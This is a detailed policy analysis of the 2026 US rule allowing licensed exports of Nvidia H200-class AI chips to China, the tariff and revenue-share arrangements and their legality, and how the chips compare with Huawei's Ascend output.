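The chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. These limits are about a third higher than the H200's figures of 15,832 and 4,800 GB/s. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably set them that high to include AMD's MI325X, which it names as the other example of an eligible chip. The regulation joins the two limits with "and", so a chip must meet both, although *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire's critique for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives them as alternatives.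 The older H100 also qualifies. The B30A, which was refused in November, would still be excluded because its implied TPP is over 28,400.

**Commercial availability.** BIS limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a law firm's client note, takes this to exclude chips designed only for export, as the H20 and B30A were. This limit appears in the rule's summary and background but not in the amended regulation. The omission makes little difference in most cases, because the cap on volume depends on American sales, and a chip that Nvidia had never sold in the United States would have a cap of zero. It could matter for a chip that went on sale there after January 2026, which would be excluded under the summary but not under the regulation.

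The applicant must certify that the sale will not delay existing or new orders from American customers for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that production for China will not divert foundry capacity from making similar or better chips for users in the United States.

A strict reading of this condition could block nearly every sale of newly made chips. CNAS pointed out that the H200 uses the same TSMC process and packaging as Blackwell, and TSMC's chief executive had described the company's advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, which had about 60 percent of the market for high-bandwidth memory, had sold its entire output through 2026. Chips already in stock would be easier to certify, because selling them uses no foundry capacity. McGuire therefore argued that the rule would stop most or all exports if officials applied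 it faithfully, and would otherwise protect very little.

The January rule's supply condition borrows heavily from the GAIN AI Act, as McGuire noted. The White House had urged Congress in November to reject that bill, which would have given American buyers priority access to controlled chips, according to Bloomberg's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). A regulation binds the administration much less than a statute would. BIS can amend its own rule at any time, and it can approve sales that fall outside the policy, because they face a presumption of denial rather than a ban.

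**The cap.** Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States since that chip first went on sale there. The regulation counts computing power rather than units:

total TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × total TPP shipped for use in the United States

For a single model with fixed specifications, this gives the same answer as counting chips.

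CNAS estimated the cap in January from outside data. Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 2 million were H200s. If 85 percent of those H200s, or 1.7 million, went to American users, the cap would be half that, or 850,000. AMD's chip adds the equivalent of about 40,000, for a total of roughly 890,000. The estimate is rough because the 85 percent comes from a survey of where the world's AI computing power is, not from H200 sales. McGuire assumed that all 2 million H200s had gone to American buyers, which put the cap at about 1 million. He noted that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered twice as many chips as that cap would allow.

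These figures cover only the chips that analysts expected Washington to approve. CNAS thought the total could reach the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if BIS also licensed the H100 and every other eligible chip. CNAS expected the cap to stay roughly level because American customers had moved on to newer chips. In its memo *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) expected the cap to rise at first by about 150,000 chips a quarter. McGuire worried more about the formula, which could allow 2.5 million of the much stronger GB300 if it were applied to Blackwell a year later.

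**Testing.** A laboratory headquartered in the United States must test every shipment there before export. The laboratory must be free of Chinese control and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It checks that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and links to other chips match the application. BIS accepts tests of a representative sample that the laboratory picks. The bureau's press release says the tests will verify "performance and security", but the regulation lists only technical capabilities.

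**Military use.** The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and that no blacklisted company is a party to the sale. The same users must not have remote access to the chips.

**Customer screening and remote access.** The Chinese buyer must describe how it screens its customers and guards the site. If it intends to rent out the computing power, the applicant must give BIS a list of remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or whose parent companies are. Such a buyer must also promise not to pass the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees, and not to give barred users remote access to those models. Without the last condition, a military user could remotely use a model that someone else had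 trained on the chips.

### What BIS can check

BIS promises to routinely confirm "relevant elements" of the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate, but its ability to do so varies a great deal.

| Condition | What BIS receives | How far BIS can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance limits | Specifications and a laboratory certificate | Well, because a laboratory measures samples |
| The 50 percent cap | The company's sales figures and supporting data | Fairly well from company records, though a buyer may later move chips abroad |
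| No delay to American orders | A certification with supporting data | Poorly, unless a customer complains and can show the cause |
| No diversion of foundry capacity | A certification with supporting data | Very poorly without TSMC's order books |
| No military user or blacklisted party | The applicant's confirmation | Names before export; actual use afterwards hardly at all |
| Screening and physical security | The buyer's description | Whether a plan exists, but not whether staff follow it |
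| Remote users and model weights | A list of users and the buyer's undertakings | Names on the list, but not activity inside a Chinese data centre |

BIS can check compliance with the conditions on the chip itself more easily than with those on what happens to it in China. IAPS noted that the H200 has no remote off switch. It also argued that a threat to withhold future chips would not deter a buyer that had already received hundreds of thousands. Officials could make the threat more effective by licensing small batches, so that each buyer still had future shipments to lose, but the rule does not require this.

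Even before export, checking customers' names may reveal little. CNAS cited researchers' finding that Huawei had probably used the company Sophgo as a front to obtain nearly three million chip components from TSMC. It also cited a study of Chinese military procurement in which nearly three-quarters of the firms with several AI contracts were civilian companies that reported no state ownership. A careful exporter could screen such a firm and find nothing against it. CNAS proposed that BIS require chips to report their location, which would help expose diversion to another site but would not reveal who was using the chips over a network.

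McGuire named Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek as likely buyers and said all three had documented ties to China's military or security services. The US Defense Department had labelled Tencent a "Chinese Military Company", but the January rule relies on BIS's own blacklist and definitions of a military user rather than that label. An exporter could therefore confirm that Tencent was eligible without contradicting the rule's text. McGuire thought the Commerce Department would rarely be able to prove that a certification was knowingly false. Applicants still had to take the risk seriously enough to gather the evidence, and *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warned clients of the cost of doing so before they could apply.

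### An application from start to finish

Suppose Nvidia applies to sell 60,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company for a data centre in China. The chip is below both performance limits and has been on sale in the United States since 2024, so the application meets those conditions.

Nvidia then reports that it has shipped 1.7 million H200s for use in the United States. At a TPP of 15,832 each, they total about 26.9 billion, half of which is 13.5 billion. If Nvidia has already exported 800,000 H200s to China, those account for 12.7 billion, and the remaining 0.8 billion is enough for 50,000 more. Nvidia would then have to cut the order by 10,000 chips or wait until it has sold another 20,000 in the United States.

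If the 50,000 chips are already in a warehouse and no American customer is waiting for them, Nvidia can fairly easily certify that it meets the supply condition. If TSMC still has to make them, Nvidia must be able to certify that they will not take packaging capacity from Blackwell chips for American buyers or delay any American order for its advanced chips.

The cloud company plans to rent the chips to a Chinese carmaker, a university in China and the Singapore branch of a Chinese games company. All three go on the list, including the Singapore branch, because its parent is Chinese. If the university is on the American blacklist, the cloud company must deny it access to the chips, or Nvidia cannot truthfully complete the certification. If the games company later wants to give its trained model to a partner that the application did not name, the cloud company needs BIS's permission first.

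BIS and the other reviewing agencies then decide. If they approve, a laboratory in the United States tests a sample, Nvidia sends BIS the certificate, and the chips can leave the country. Officials largely decide how closely to examine each step. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales. If so, applicants may have faced a less strict review than the published conditions suggest.

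### Why the chips had to pass through the United States

The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so the 50,000 chips in this example would not qualify if Nvidia shipped them straight from Taiwan. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) stressed that shipments to China from any other country, and transfers within China, stay under the presumption of denial. Since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, chips bound for China must go to the United States first to qualify.

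The 25 percent payment explains the detour better than the testing requirement, which is one reason for it, because BIS could have let an approved American laboratory do the same testing in Taiwan. On 14 January, the day after BIS released the rule, Trump imposed a 25 percent import tariff on the H200 and MI325X. The US Constitution restricts taxes on exports, and both CNAS and IAPS concluded that bringing the chips into the country allowed the government to collect its share as an import tariff instead. The rule does not mention the tariff, but the route makes little sense without it, so raising revenue helped determine how the security policy worked.

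The rule also keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. If the cloud company in the example wanted the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia, it would not qualify. The law firm Pillsbury observed that corporate structure alone can disqualify a buyer. McGuire saw a benefit in this, since Chinese firms could not use American chips to compete with American cloud providers abroad, but also a drawback, since every H200 they bought would end up inside China, where BIS has the least access.

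Chinese firms could still look for computing power in data centres owned by other companies. In November 2026, BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million. That is roughly the power of 760 H200s. None of the main changes that the law firm lists affects the January policy on sales to China itself, which opened a route for as many as 850,000 H200s to enter the country.

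## How did the US government take a share of the sales, and was that lawful?

The US government charges a 25 percent tariff on H200 chips bound for China when they enter the United States for testing. The tariff replaced a looser arrangement from August 2025, under which Nvidia and AMD were to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from weaker chips. Erik Jensen, a law professor who has studied the history of the constitutional ban on export taxes, told Fortune that he knew of nothing like the August deal.

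### The 15 percent deal

Trump and Huang agreed on the payment on 6 August, two days before the government issued the first licences, according to the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group. Trump told reporters on 11 August that when Huang asked to sell the H20 in China, he replied, "I want you to pay us as a country something." Trump asked for 20 percent and Huang talked him down to 15. The administration had assured Nvidia three weeks earlier that it would get the licences, so Trump was charging for approval that the company thought it had already secured.

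An unnamed US official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* said Nvidia and AMD would both pay 15 percent of their total revenue from the chips. The official expected the deal to cover Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308.

Officials do not seem to have put these terms into any licence or rule. Some BIS lawyers learned of the deal from the press, and one BIS official said the licences did not include it as a condition. At the end of August, Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it. In a filing quoted by Fortune (2025), Nvidia warned that a request for a share of its revenue could expose the company to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay.

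Sales were far smaller than the roughly $13 billion implied by one Wall Street research firm's forecast that the arrangement would raise about $2 billion. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, reports about $60 million in revenue from H20s under the August licences, 15 percent of which is $9 million. AMD reported about $390 million in MI308 revenue from China in the last quarter of 2025, 15 percent of which would be $58.5 million. Together the two companies would have owed less than $70 million on these sales. It is unclear whether they paid it, because both figures are for revenue and Nvidia mentions no payment to the government where it reports its figure.

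### How the 25 percent tariff works

When Trump announced the H200 decision in December, he did not say what the government would take 25 percent of. His Proclamation 11,002 of 14 January 2026 made it an *ad valorem* import tariff, charged as a percentage of the chips' value. The proclamation relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups, public bodies and most other domestic uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) found it unclear whether the tariff would apply to any chips that stayed in the country.

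Suppose Nvidia sells 10,000 H200s to a licensed Chinese buyer for $25,000 each, or $250 million in all. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia ships them to the United States. If Nvidia declares them to customs at the sale price, it owes 25 percent of that, or $62.5 million. After the required testing, Nvidia exports the chips to China under its licence. It keeps $187.5 million, from which it must cover the cost of making them.

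The government's share would be smaller if the declared value were lower than the sale price. Customs officers normally value goods at the price paid when they are sold for export to the United States. If that sale is the one between Nvidia and its manufacturers, the price might be $10,000 a chip. The tariff would then be $25 million, only 10 percent of Nvidia's revenue from the deal. Revenue can also include networking equipment or support that was not part of the imported goods. Trump spoke of getting 25 percent of the chips "in terms of the dollar value", which does not specify whether he meant the declared value or the sale price.

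Nvidia also owes the tariff sooner. It is due when the chips enter the United States, even if China later refuses to let them in, whereas under the August arrangement Nvidia would owe nothing until it had made a sale.

In its report for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia told investors that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers and did not expect to. The tariff has therefore come out of Nvidia's profit, whereas the Tax Policy Center had expected the August levy to raise the price of American chips in China.

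Sales figures give a rough idea of how much the government has collected. In the July quarter, Nvidia's Hopper shipments to China were less than 1 percent of its $89 billion data-centre revenue, so the tariff on them was probably below $225 million. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The tariff on those would be $600 million if Nvidia declared them at the sale price, or $240 million if it declared them at 40 percent of that price, as in the second version of the example. Chips that Nvidia had imported but not yet sold would add to these amounts.

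### The constitutional ban on export taxes

The Constitution's Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from ..." Some delegates to the 1787 Constitutional Convention, including Alexander Hamilton, wanted the new government to be able to tax exports, but southern states that depended on selling crops fiercely opposed it.

The Supreme Court has applied the ban on export taxes broadly. It struck down a tax on export bills of lading, the shipping documents that accompany every cargo, and taxes on marine insurance for export shipments, because these were in effect taxes on exporting. But it allowed an income tax on a company that mainly exported, because the tax applied to businesses in general.

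A charge is also lawful if it is a user fee, which pays for something the government provides. Jensen's example is a docking fee at a government-run port. Courts look at whether the charge depends on the quantity or value of the goods, and at how closely it matches the exporter's use of the service. A flat $500 for an inspection that costs the government about $500 would probably count as a user fee. Fifteen percent of revenue is $1,500 on a $10,000 chip and $3,750 on a $25,000 chip, though BIS may do the same work on both licences. Jensen did not see how the August payments could be anything but a tax.

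It would be just as hard to justify the 25 percent tariff as a user fee, because it also depends on the chips' value and a private laboratory does the testing. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration did not appear to have claimed it was one.

The government has a better defence of the 15 percent deal, which is that many of the chips are not exported from any American state. William Reinsch, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pointed out that many go to China from Taiwan, although they are subject to American export controls. Dong (2026) makes the fullest case against both charges in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, but concedes that some court decisions support this reading and that the Supreme Court has not ruled directly on it.

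The government could also argue that the companies agreed to pay. That argument is weaker because, by Trump's own account, Nvidia would not have got its licences without agreeing.

The administration gave up the geographic defence when it routed the H200 through the United States, because the chips now leave for China from American soil. But this lets it argue that the tariff is a tax on imports. Its defenders can add that the tariff doesn't cover exactly the chips that are exported, since it might apply to some chips for domestic use and would not apply to a chip made in the United States and sold to China.

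However, the Congressional Research Service noted that Nvidia would probably not import these chips if BIS did not require testing in the United States. A court could therefore see the tariff as a tax on goods already on their way abroad. The Service considered the outcome uncertain. Challengers seem to have the better argument, because the Supreme Court has held that how a tax works in practice matters more than its label, and this tariff may in practice apply only to chips headed for export.

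Eric Talley of Columbia Law School pointed out in the government's favour that a ban has the same economic effect as an infinitely high tax, so a 15 percent levy is milder than the ban it replaced. But the Constitution's Export Clause forbids taxing exports, even though the government has broad authority to ban them on national security grounds.

### The ban on licence fees

ECRA, the export control statute, also provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an export licence application.

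Trump came close to describing the August deal as such a fee when he said he wanted money in return for approving the sales. The government could reply that an application still costs nothing and that the licences do not mention the payment. On a narrow reading of the Act, a charge on completed sales is not a charge for considering an application, but the words "in connection with" make that reading harder to defend. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing in the Biden administration, called the legal authority "murky" even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process.

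The tariff separates the payment further from the licence, because customs officials collect it under a different statute. Vivian Dong, a former litigator who works for the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, considers this separation purely formal. In Dong's view, the tariff is still a payment for a licence, and the administration has only changed where it is collected.

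The Congressional Research Service thought the Act might well bar the government from using another statute to charge for a licence. It noted that Trump imposed the tariff at about the same time as BIS issued its rule, and that the tariff seemed designed to carry out the same bargain. It also set out the government's reply, which again relies on the fact that the chips subject to the tariff are not exactly the ones that go to China. It found no court decision interpreting the ban on fees, so a ruling is hard to predict.

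A challenger would first have to persuade a court to hear the case. ECRA exempts BIS from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people usually challenge federal agencies. Courts can still intervene when an agency plainly exceeds its powers and violates a specific, mandatory prohibition. Dong argues that the fee ban is such a prohibition, and that two earlier challenges to BIS's authority failed because the plaintiffs could not identify one. The government would probably ask the court to defer on national security, but Dong argues that a judge can rule on the payment without second-guessing BIS's assessment of the chips.

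This argument is stronger against the 15 percent share than against the tariff. To strike down the tariff on this ground, a court would have to find that a customs duty imposed under another law plainly violates a ban on licence fees. If lawyers can reasonably disagree about what "in connection with" covers, the violation may not be plain enough.

### Whether Section 232 supports the tariff

The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, so the president needs a statute to impose a new tax. The August deal had no such statute. Dong cites *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court distinguished fees that cover the cost of a service from charges that raise general revenue. A share of chip sales looks like a charge that raises general revenue.

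Trump could at least invoke Section 232 for the tariff. The Supreme Court accepted in 1976 that the power to "adjust the imports" of an article includes charging money for them. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, it held that the president could not impose tariffs under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Court contrasted that law with Section 232, which authorises duties. A president can therefore impose a tariff under Section 232 after the required investigation, but the tariff must adjust imports to deal with a threat to national security.

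This tariff is a poor way to reduce US dependence on foreign chips. According to the proclamation, the Commerce Secretary found that the United States made too few chips for its own needs and depended on foreign suppliers. Yet the proclamation exempts most or all of the imported chips that Americans use, which are the source of that dependence. It taxes chips that enter the country briefly, and only because BIS requires them to be tested there. BIS has in effect created imports that would not otherwise exist, and Trump has taxed them. The Congressional Research Service suggested that this might amount to "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", whereas the law authorises imposing tariffs to adjust imports.

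Defenders of the tariff can reply that it encourages domestic production, as the Secretary wanted, because a manufacturer could avoid it by making its China-bound chips in the United States. That incentive is real, but it affects only chips for sale to China. Defenders can also cite the leeway that courts have traditionally given presidents under Section 232, though the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* may have reduced that leeway to some extent. The Secretary's report was still not public in March 2026, so outsiders could not check whether it contained a better justification.

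Congress could resolve the disputes over Section 232 and the fee ban by amending the laws, but it could not authorise a charge that violates the Export Clause. One bill before the House, H.R. 6875, would instead bar licences for certain chips to China unless Congress approved each one by joint resolution.

### Who could sue

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means it must show that the government's action causes or threatens a concrete injury to it and that a ruling could remedy that injury. Nvidia and AMD have the most obvious injury because they pay the charges, but they also have a good reason not to sue, since the government could refuse their licences if they won. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, did not expect them to sue over a deal they had accepted, but he thought other exporters eventually would if such fees became routine.

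Dong argues that many others could sue. One group consists of businesses that lose out when Chinese firms get more American chips:

- chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon, which compete with Nvidia in China
- cloud companies such as Amazon and Oracle, which rent computing power to Chinese customers
- AI developers such as OpenAI, which compete with the buyers
- American customers that might face higher prices or longer waits for chips
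- companies such as Apple and Qualcomm, which compete with Nvidia for TSMC's capacity

The licences harm these businesses, but the charge does not, so the businesses must show a link between the two. Dong draws that link from Trump's statements, which suggest that he would not have allowed the sales without the payments. Even if a court struck down the charge, the businesses might not benefit, because the administration could keep licensing the chips without the charge and Huawei would face the same competition.

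The charge itself would harm the other group, which includes Chinese buyers, if they pay higher prices, and American states that tax Nvidia's income. Nvidia has said it could not pass on the tariff, which weakens the buyers' case but helps the states', because the tariff would then reduce the company's taxable profit. If the tariff cut Nvidia's net income by $600 million, a state that taxed a tenth of that income at 9 percent would lose $5.4 million.

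A weakness in the states' case is the assumption that Nvidia would have made the same sales without the charge and kept more of the money. Huawei and the cloud companies would have to argue that there would have been no licences without the charge. Both claims cannot be true of the same licence, and if Huawei and the cloud companies are right, the states have gained tax revenue from sales that would not otherwise have happened.

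In January 2026, two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in a Delaware state court, arguing that ECRA barred the government from demanding the payments, according to a March 2026 Congressional Research Service analysis. They asked for access to company records and did not ask the court to end the arrangement. Even if they won, the tariff would remain in place.

### The objection that security has a price

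Many critics would have opposed the charge even if it were legal. Krishnamoorthi, who had also objected to the H20's return, argued that if the chips endangered national security, the government should ban them rather than make money from them. He said that putting a price on security concerns signalled to China and American allies that the country's principles were "negotiable for the right fee". Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said in Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025) that risking security for tax revenue effectively amounted to cutting the defence budget.

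Harrell worried that agencies would approve dangerous exports because they wanted the cash. The sums were probably too small to be a major motive for the government as a whole. Even the $2 billion forecast for the August deal was only about 0.05% of the $4.1 trillion that the Tax Policy Center says the 2025 budget law added to the fiscal gap. Trump may still have wanted to be seen getting something in return.

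The administration's main reply was that selling the chips did not compromise national security. Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said China already had an equivalent under another name. Bessent and the White House made the same argument. Reinsch reported a more careful version, that the H20 and MI308 were below the existing control limits and so should not count as a threat.

If the H20 was harmless, however, the government had no security reason to require a licence for it, and Nvidia was paying to lift a restriction that should not have existed. The payment also did nothing to reduce any danger the chip did pose. The reply about control limits does not work for the H200, which far exceeds them. The administration had to argue that the benefits of selling that chip outweighed the risks, and the tariff adds nothing obvious to that argument except the money it raises.

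In August 2025, Bessent said on Bloomberg television that the arrangement might spread to other industries over time. "Now that we have the model and the beta test, why not expand it?" he said. Four months later, Trump raised the rate and extended the approach to a much stronger chip. Export Compliance Daily reported that former officials and industry lawyers were already asking whether the government might strike similar deals over sales to blacklisted buyers.

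The administration tended to present the August deal as a kind of business partnership. The Tax Policy Center called it an unusual one, because the government would share the gains but not the losses. That description also fit the H200 tariff. In the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, Nvidia took a $400 million charge for H200 inventory and purchase commitments after demand fell, but it still owed the full tariff on every chip it brought through the United States on the way to China.

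## Would the chips have helped China more than they held back Huawei?

An H200 sold to a Chinese company adds to China's computing power. It may also replace an order for Huawei's Ascend chips, denying Huawei revenue and experience. Whether the sales served American security depends on which effect is larger. That depends largely on how good Huawei's chips are and how many it can make.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Date | Approximate price |
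|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 2024 | $10,000–13,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 2024 | $34,000–55,000 |
| Nvidia B30A | about 30,000 | half that of a B300 | 4.0 TB/s | proposed 2025, refused | $22,500 |
| Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | early 2025 | $30,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 8,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | early 2026 | no good figure |
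| Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | late 2026 | $20,000 |
| Ascend 960DT | about 16,000 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | planned for early 2027 | unknown |

The B30A's figures and most of the prices come from the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). The 910C's score is calculated from the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), which says the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than the 910C. The 950 chips' specifications come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. The 960DT's memory figures come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026), and its score assumes that it will be twice as fast as the 950, as Huawei plans.

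The prices are much less certain than the specifications. A single H200 reportedly cost $40,000 to $55,000 in May 2025, but the Institute's later comparisons of performance per dollar imply about $34,000. The price of the 910C also comes from those comparisons, and Epoch AI assumed the $20,000 price for the 950DT.

### How good the H200 is

The H200 is closer in performance to the refused B30A than it is in TPP score. Much of the B30A's higher score comes from its ability to calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H200 and other Hopper chips lack. At 8 bits, the full-size B300 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second, so a B30A with half its power would perform about 2,250, or 14 percent more than the H200. The H200 also has a fifth more memory bandwidth than the B30A. When Trump approved the H200, AI companies were still training their large models at 8 or 16 bits, so for training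 the H200 was nearly as fast as the chip he had refused, though more expensive.

Nvidia advertises Blackwell as 30 times better than the H200 at inference. The Institute for Progress broke that figure down:

- A factor of 2 comes from running the model at 4 bits on Blackwell and at 8 bits on the H200, although the H200 can also store a model's weights at 4 bits.
- A factor of 3.5 comes from linking 72 Blackwell chips closely together while H200s work in groups of eight.
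- A factor of 2.5 comes from comparing one chip with one chip, although the H200 is cheaper.

Dividing 30 by all three leaves an advantage of about 1.7. The second adjustment favors the H200 because it assumes that Chinese engineers could link the chips in larger groups than Nvidia now supports. Industry experts told the Institute that without these larger groups, the H200 would be 2.5 to 5 times less cost-effective at serving a typical large model.

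The Institute estimated that a cluster of H200s for training would cost about 50 percent more than an equally fast cluster of B300s. Matching one eight-chip B300 server at 8-bit precision takes 2.25 H200 servers, which together cost about 23 percent more to rent, need 2.25 times as much networking and use about 52 percent more energy. In a typical cluster, servers account for 71 percent of the cost, networking for 19 percent and energy for 10 percent, so the total is 0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52, or about 1.45 times the cost of the B300 cluster.

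A Chinese developer could make up for much of the 18-month lead that American officials had counted on if it spent more and could buy enough H200s. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) therefore argued that the important question was whether the United States would sell China a few hundred thousand of them or several million.

### One Ascend chip and a roomful of them

On paper, the 910C has about three-quarters of the H200's arithmetic speed and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth, but it does worse in practice. DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed 60 percent as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The usual explanation is software, which determines how much of a chip's theoretical speed a program can use.

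Huawei's next chip, the 950, was slower. The Council took its lower TPP as a sign that Huawei was struggling to make advanced chips in China. Epoch AI attributes the lower speed to a change in who makes the dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. TSMC reportedly made many of the dies for the 910C, but for the 950 Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, whose process produces more defects. A large die is more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei shrank each of the chip's two dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, giving up speed to get more working chips.

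Huawei compensates by linking more chips. CloudMatrix 384, the system that impressed American officials, uses 384 of Huawei's 910C chips. Its combined TPP is about 4.6 million, compared with about 2.9 million for an Nvidia NVL72 with 72 Blackwell chips, so the officials were right that the Huawei system could match Nvidia's. But a customer who needs more computing power can also connect several Nvidia racks, and the best Blackwell servers deliver 2.5 times as much processing per watt as the CloudMatrix. China has plenty of electricity, so the number of chips the system uses is probably the greater drawback.

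The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 chips. In Nvidia's NVL72, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei cannot provide that for thousands of chips, so it arranges them in racks of 64 and groups of 1,024, and data for a distant chip must pass through several shared connections. Performance depends on whether the software can keep most traffic between nearby chips. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to compare them with Nvidia's.

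Huawei also cannot make many of its AI systems. Using production forecasts it considered very generous, the Council calculated that Huawei could build fewer than about 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027. It expected Nvidia to build almost 300,000 comparable rack-sized systems in the same period.

### How many chips Huawei can make

In June 2025, the Commerce Department estimated Huawei's output for the year at 200,000 AI chips. Three months later, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated it at 805,000. Much of the difference comes from dies that Huawei was not allowed to have.

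The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Huawei got around this by ordering through the Chinese chip designers Sophgo and, according to Rhodium Group, PowerAir. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. Each 910C contains two dies, so this was enough for up to 1.45 million 910Cs, before any losses in packaging. Rhodium Group noted that the government's figure of 200,000 described Huawei's production capacity, while estimates of 700,000 or more accounted for the TSMC dies.

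A finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China could barely make in 2025. The US announced its controls on this memory on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Between those dates, South Korea's Samsung shipped seven million stacks of it to China. Patel and colleagues put China's total at about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910C chips.

Press reports add to the confusion by counting dies. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*, citing Bloomberg, said Huawei planned to make 600,000 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. Each 910C uses two dies, so even if all those dies went into 910Cs, they would make only 800,000 chips. According to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, the projections also included dies already in stock and relied on Huawei's own estimates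 of how many would work.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | none | Probably excludes the TSMC dies |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | about 300,000 | 600,000 | The 910C only |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | The 2026 figure assumes Chinese-made memory alone |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median, December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | Half of the 2026 chips are 950s |
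| Council on Foreign Relations, high, December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million | Deliberately generous |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | All Ascend models, including those with slower memory |

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 as the foreign memory ran out. Epoch AI later estimated that it would nearly double, mainly because Huawei had found a way to use less of the scarce memory. The 950PR probably uses a cheaper kind, similar to the memory in phones, with half the bandwidth of the 910C's. Huawei designed the chip for prefill, the reading of prompts, where memory speed matters less. Patel and colleagues had considered such memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for serving leading models on a large scale.

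Of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate, 750,000 are 950PRs. Another 430,000 are 910Cs using stockpiled or smuggled memory. The rest are 950DTs, 240,000 with Chinese memory and 80,000 with smuggled memory. Epoch AI describes its smuggling figures as highly speculative. Its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units.

Most of these chips are weak, so 1.5 million of them have only as much arithmetic capacity as 880,000 H100s or H200s.

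### What H200 sales would add

For training, which depends mostly on arithmetic speed, replacing 100,000 H200s would take about 669,000 H20s (100,000 × 15,832 ÷ 2,368). For generating replies, which depends mostly on memory bandwidth, it would take 120,000 (100,000 × 4.8 ÷ 4.0). The move from the H20 to the H200 therefore did far more for China's ability to train models than to run them.

CNAS expected the January rule to allow up to about 890,000 H200s, which would have the arithmetic capacity of almost six million H20s. That is roughly four times the capacity of all the H20s Nvidia had made by the end of 2025, which the Institute for Progress estimated at about 1.46 million chips.

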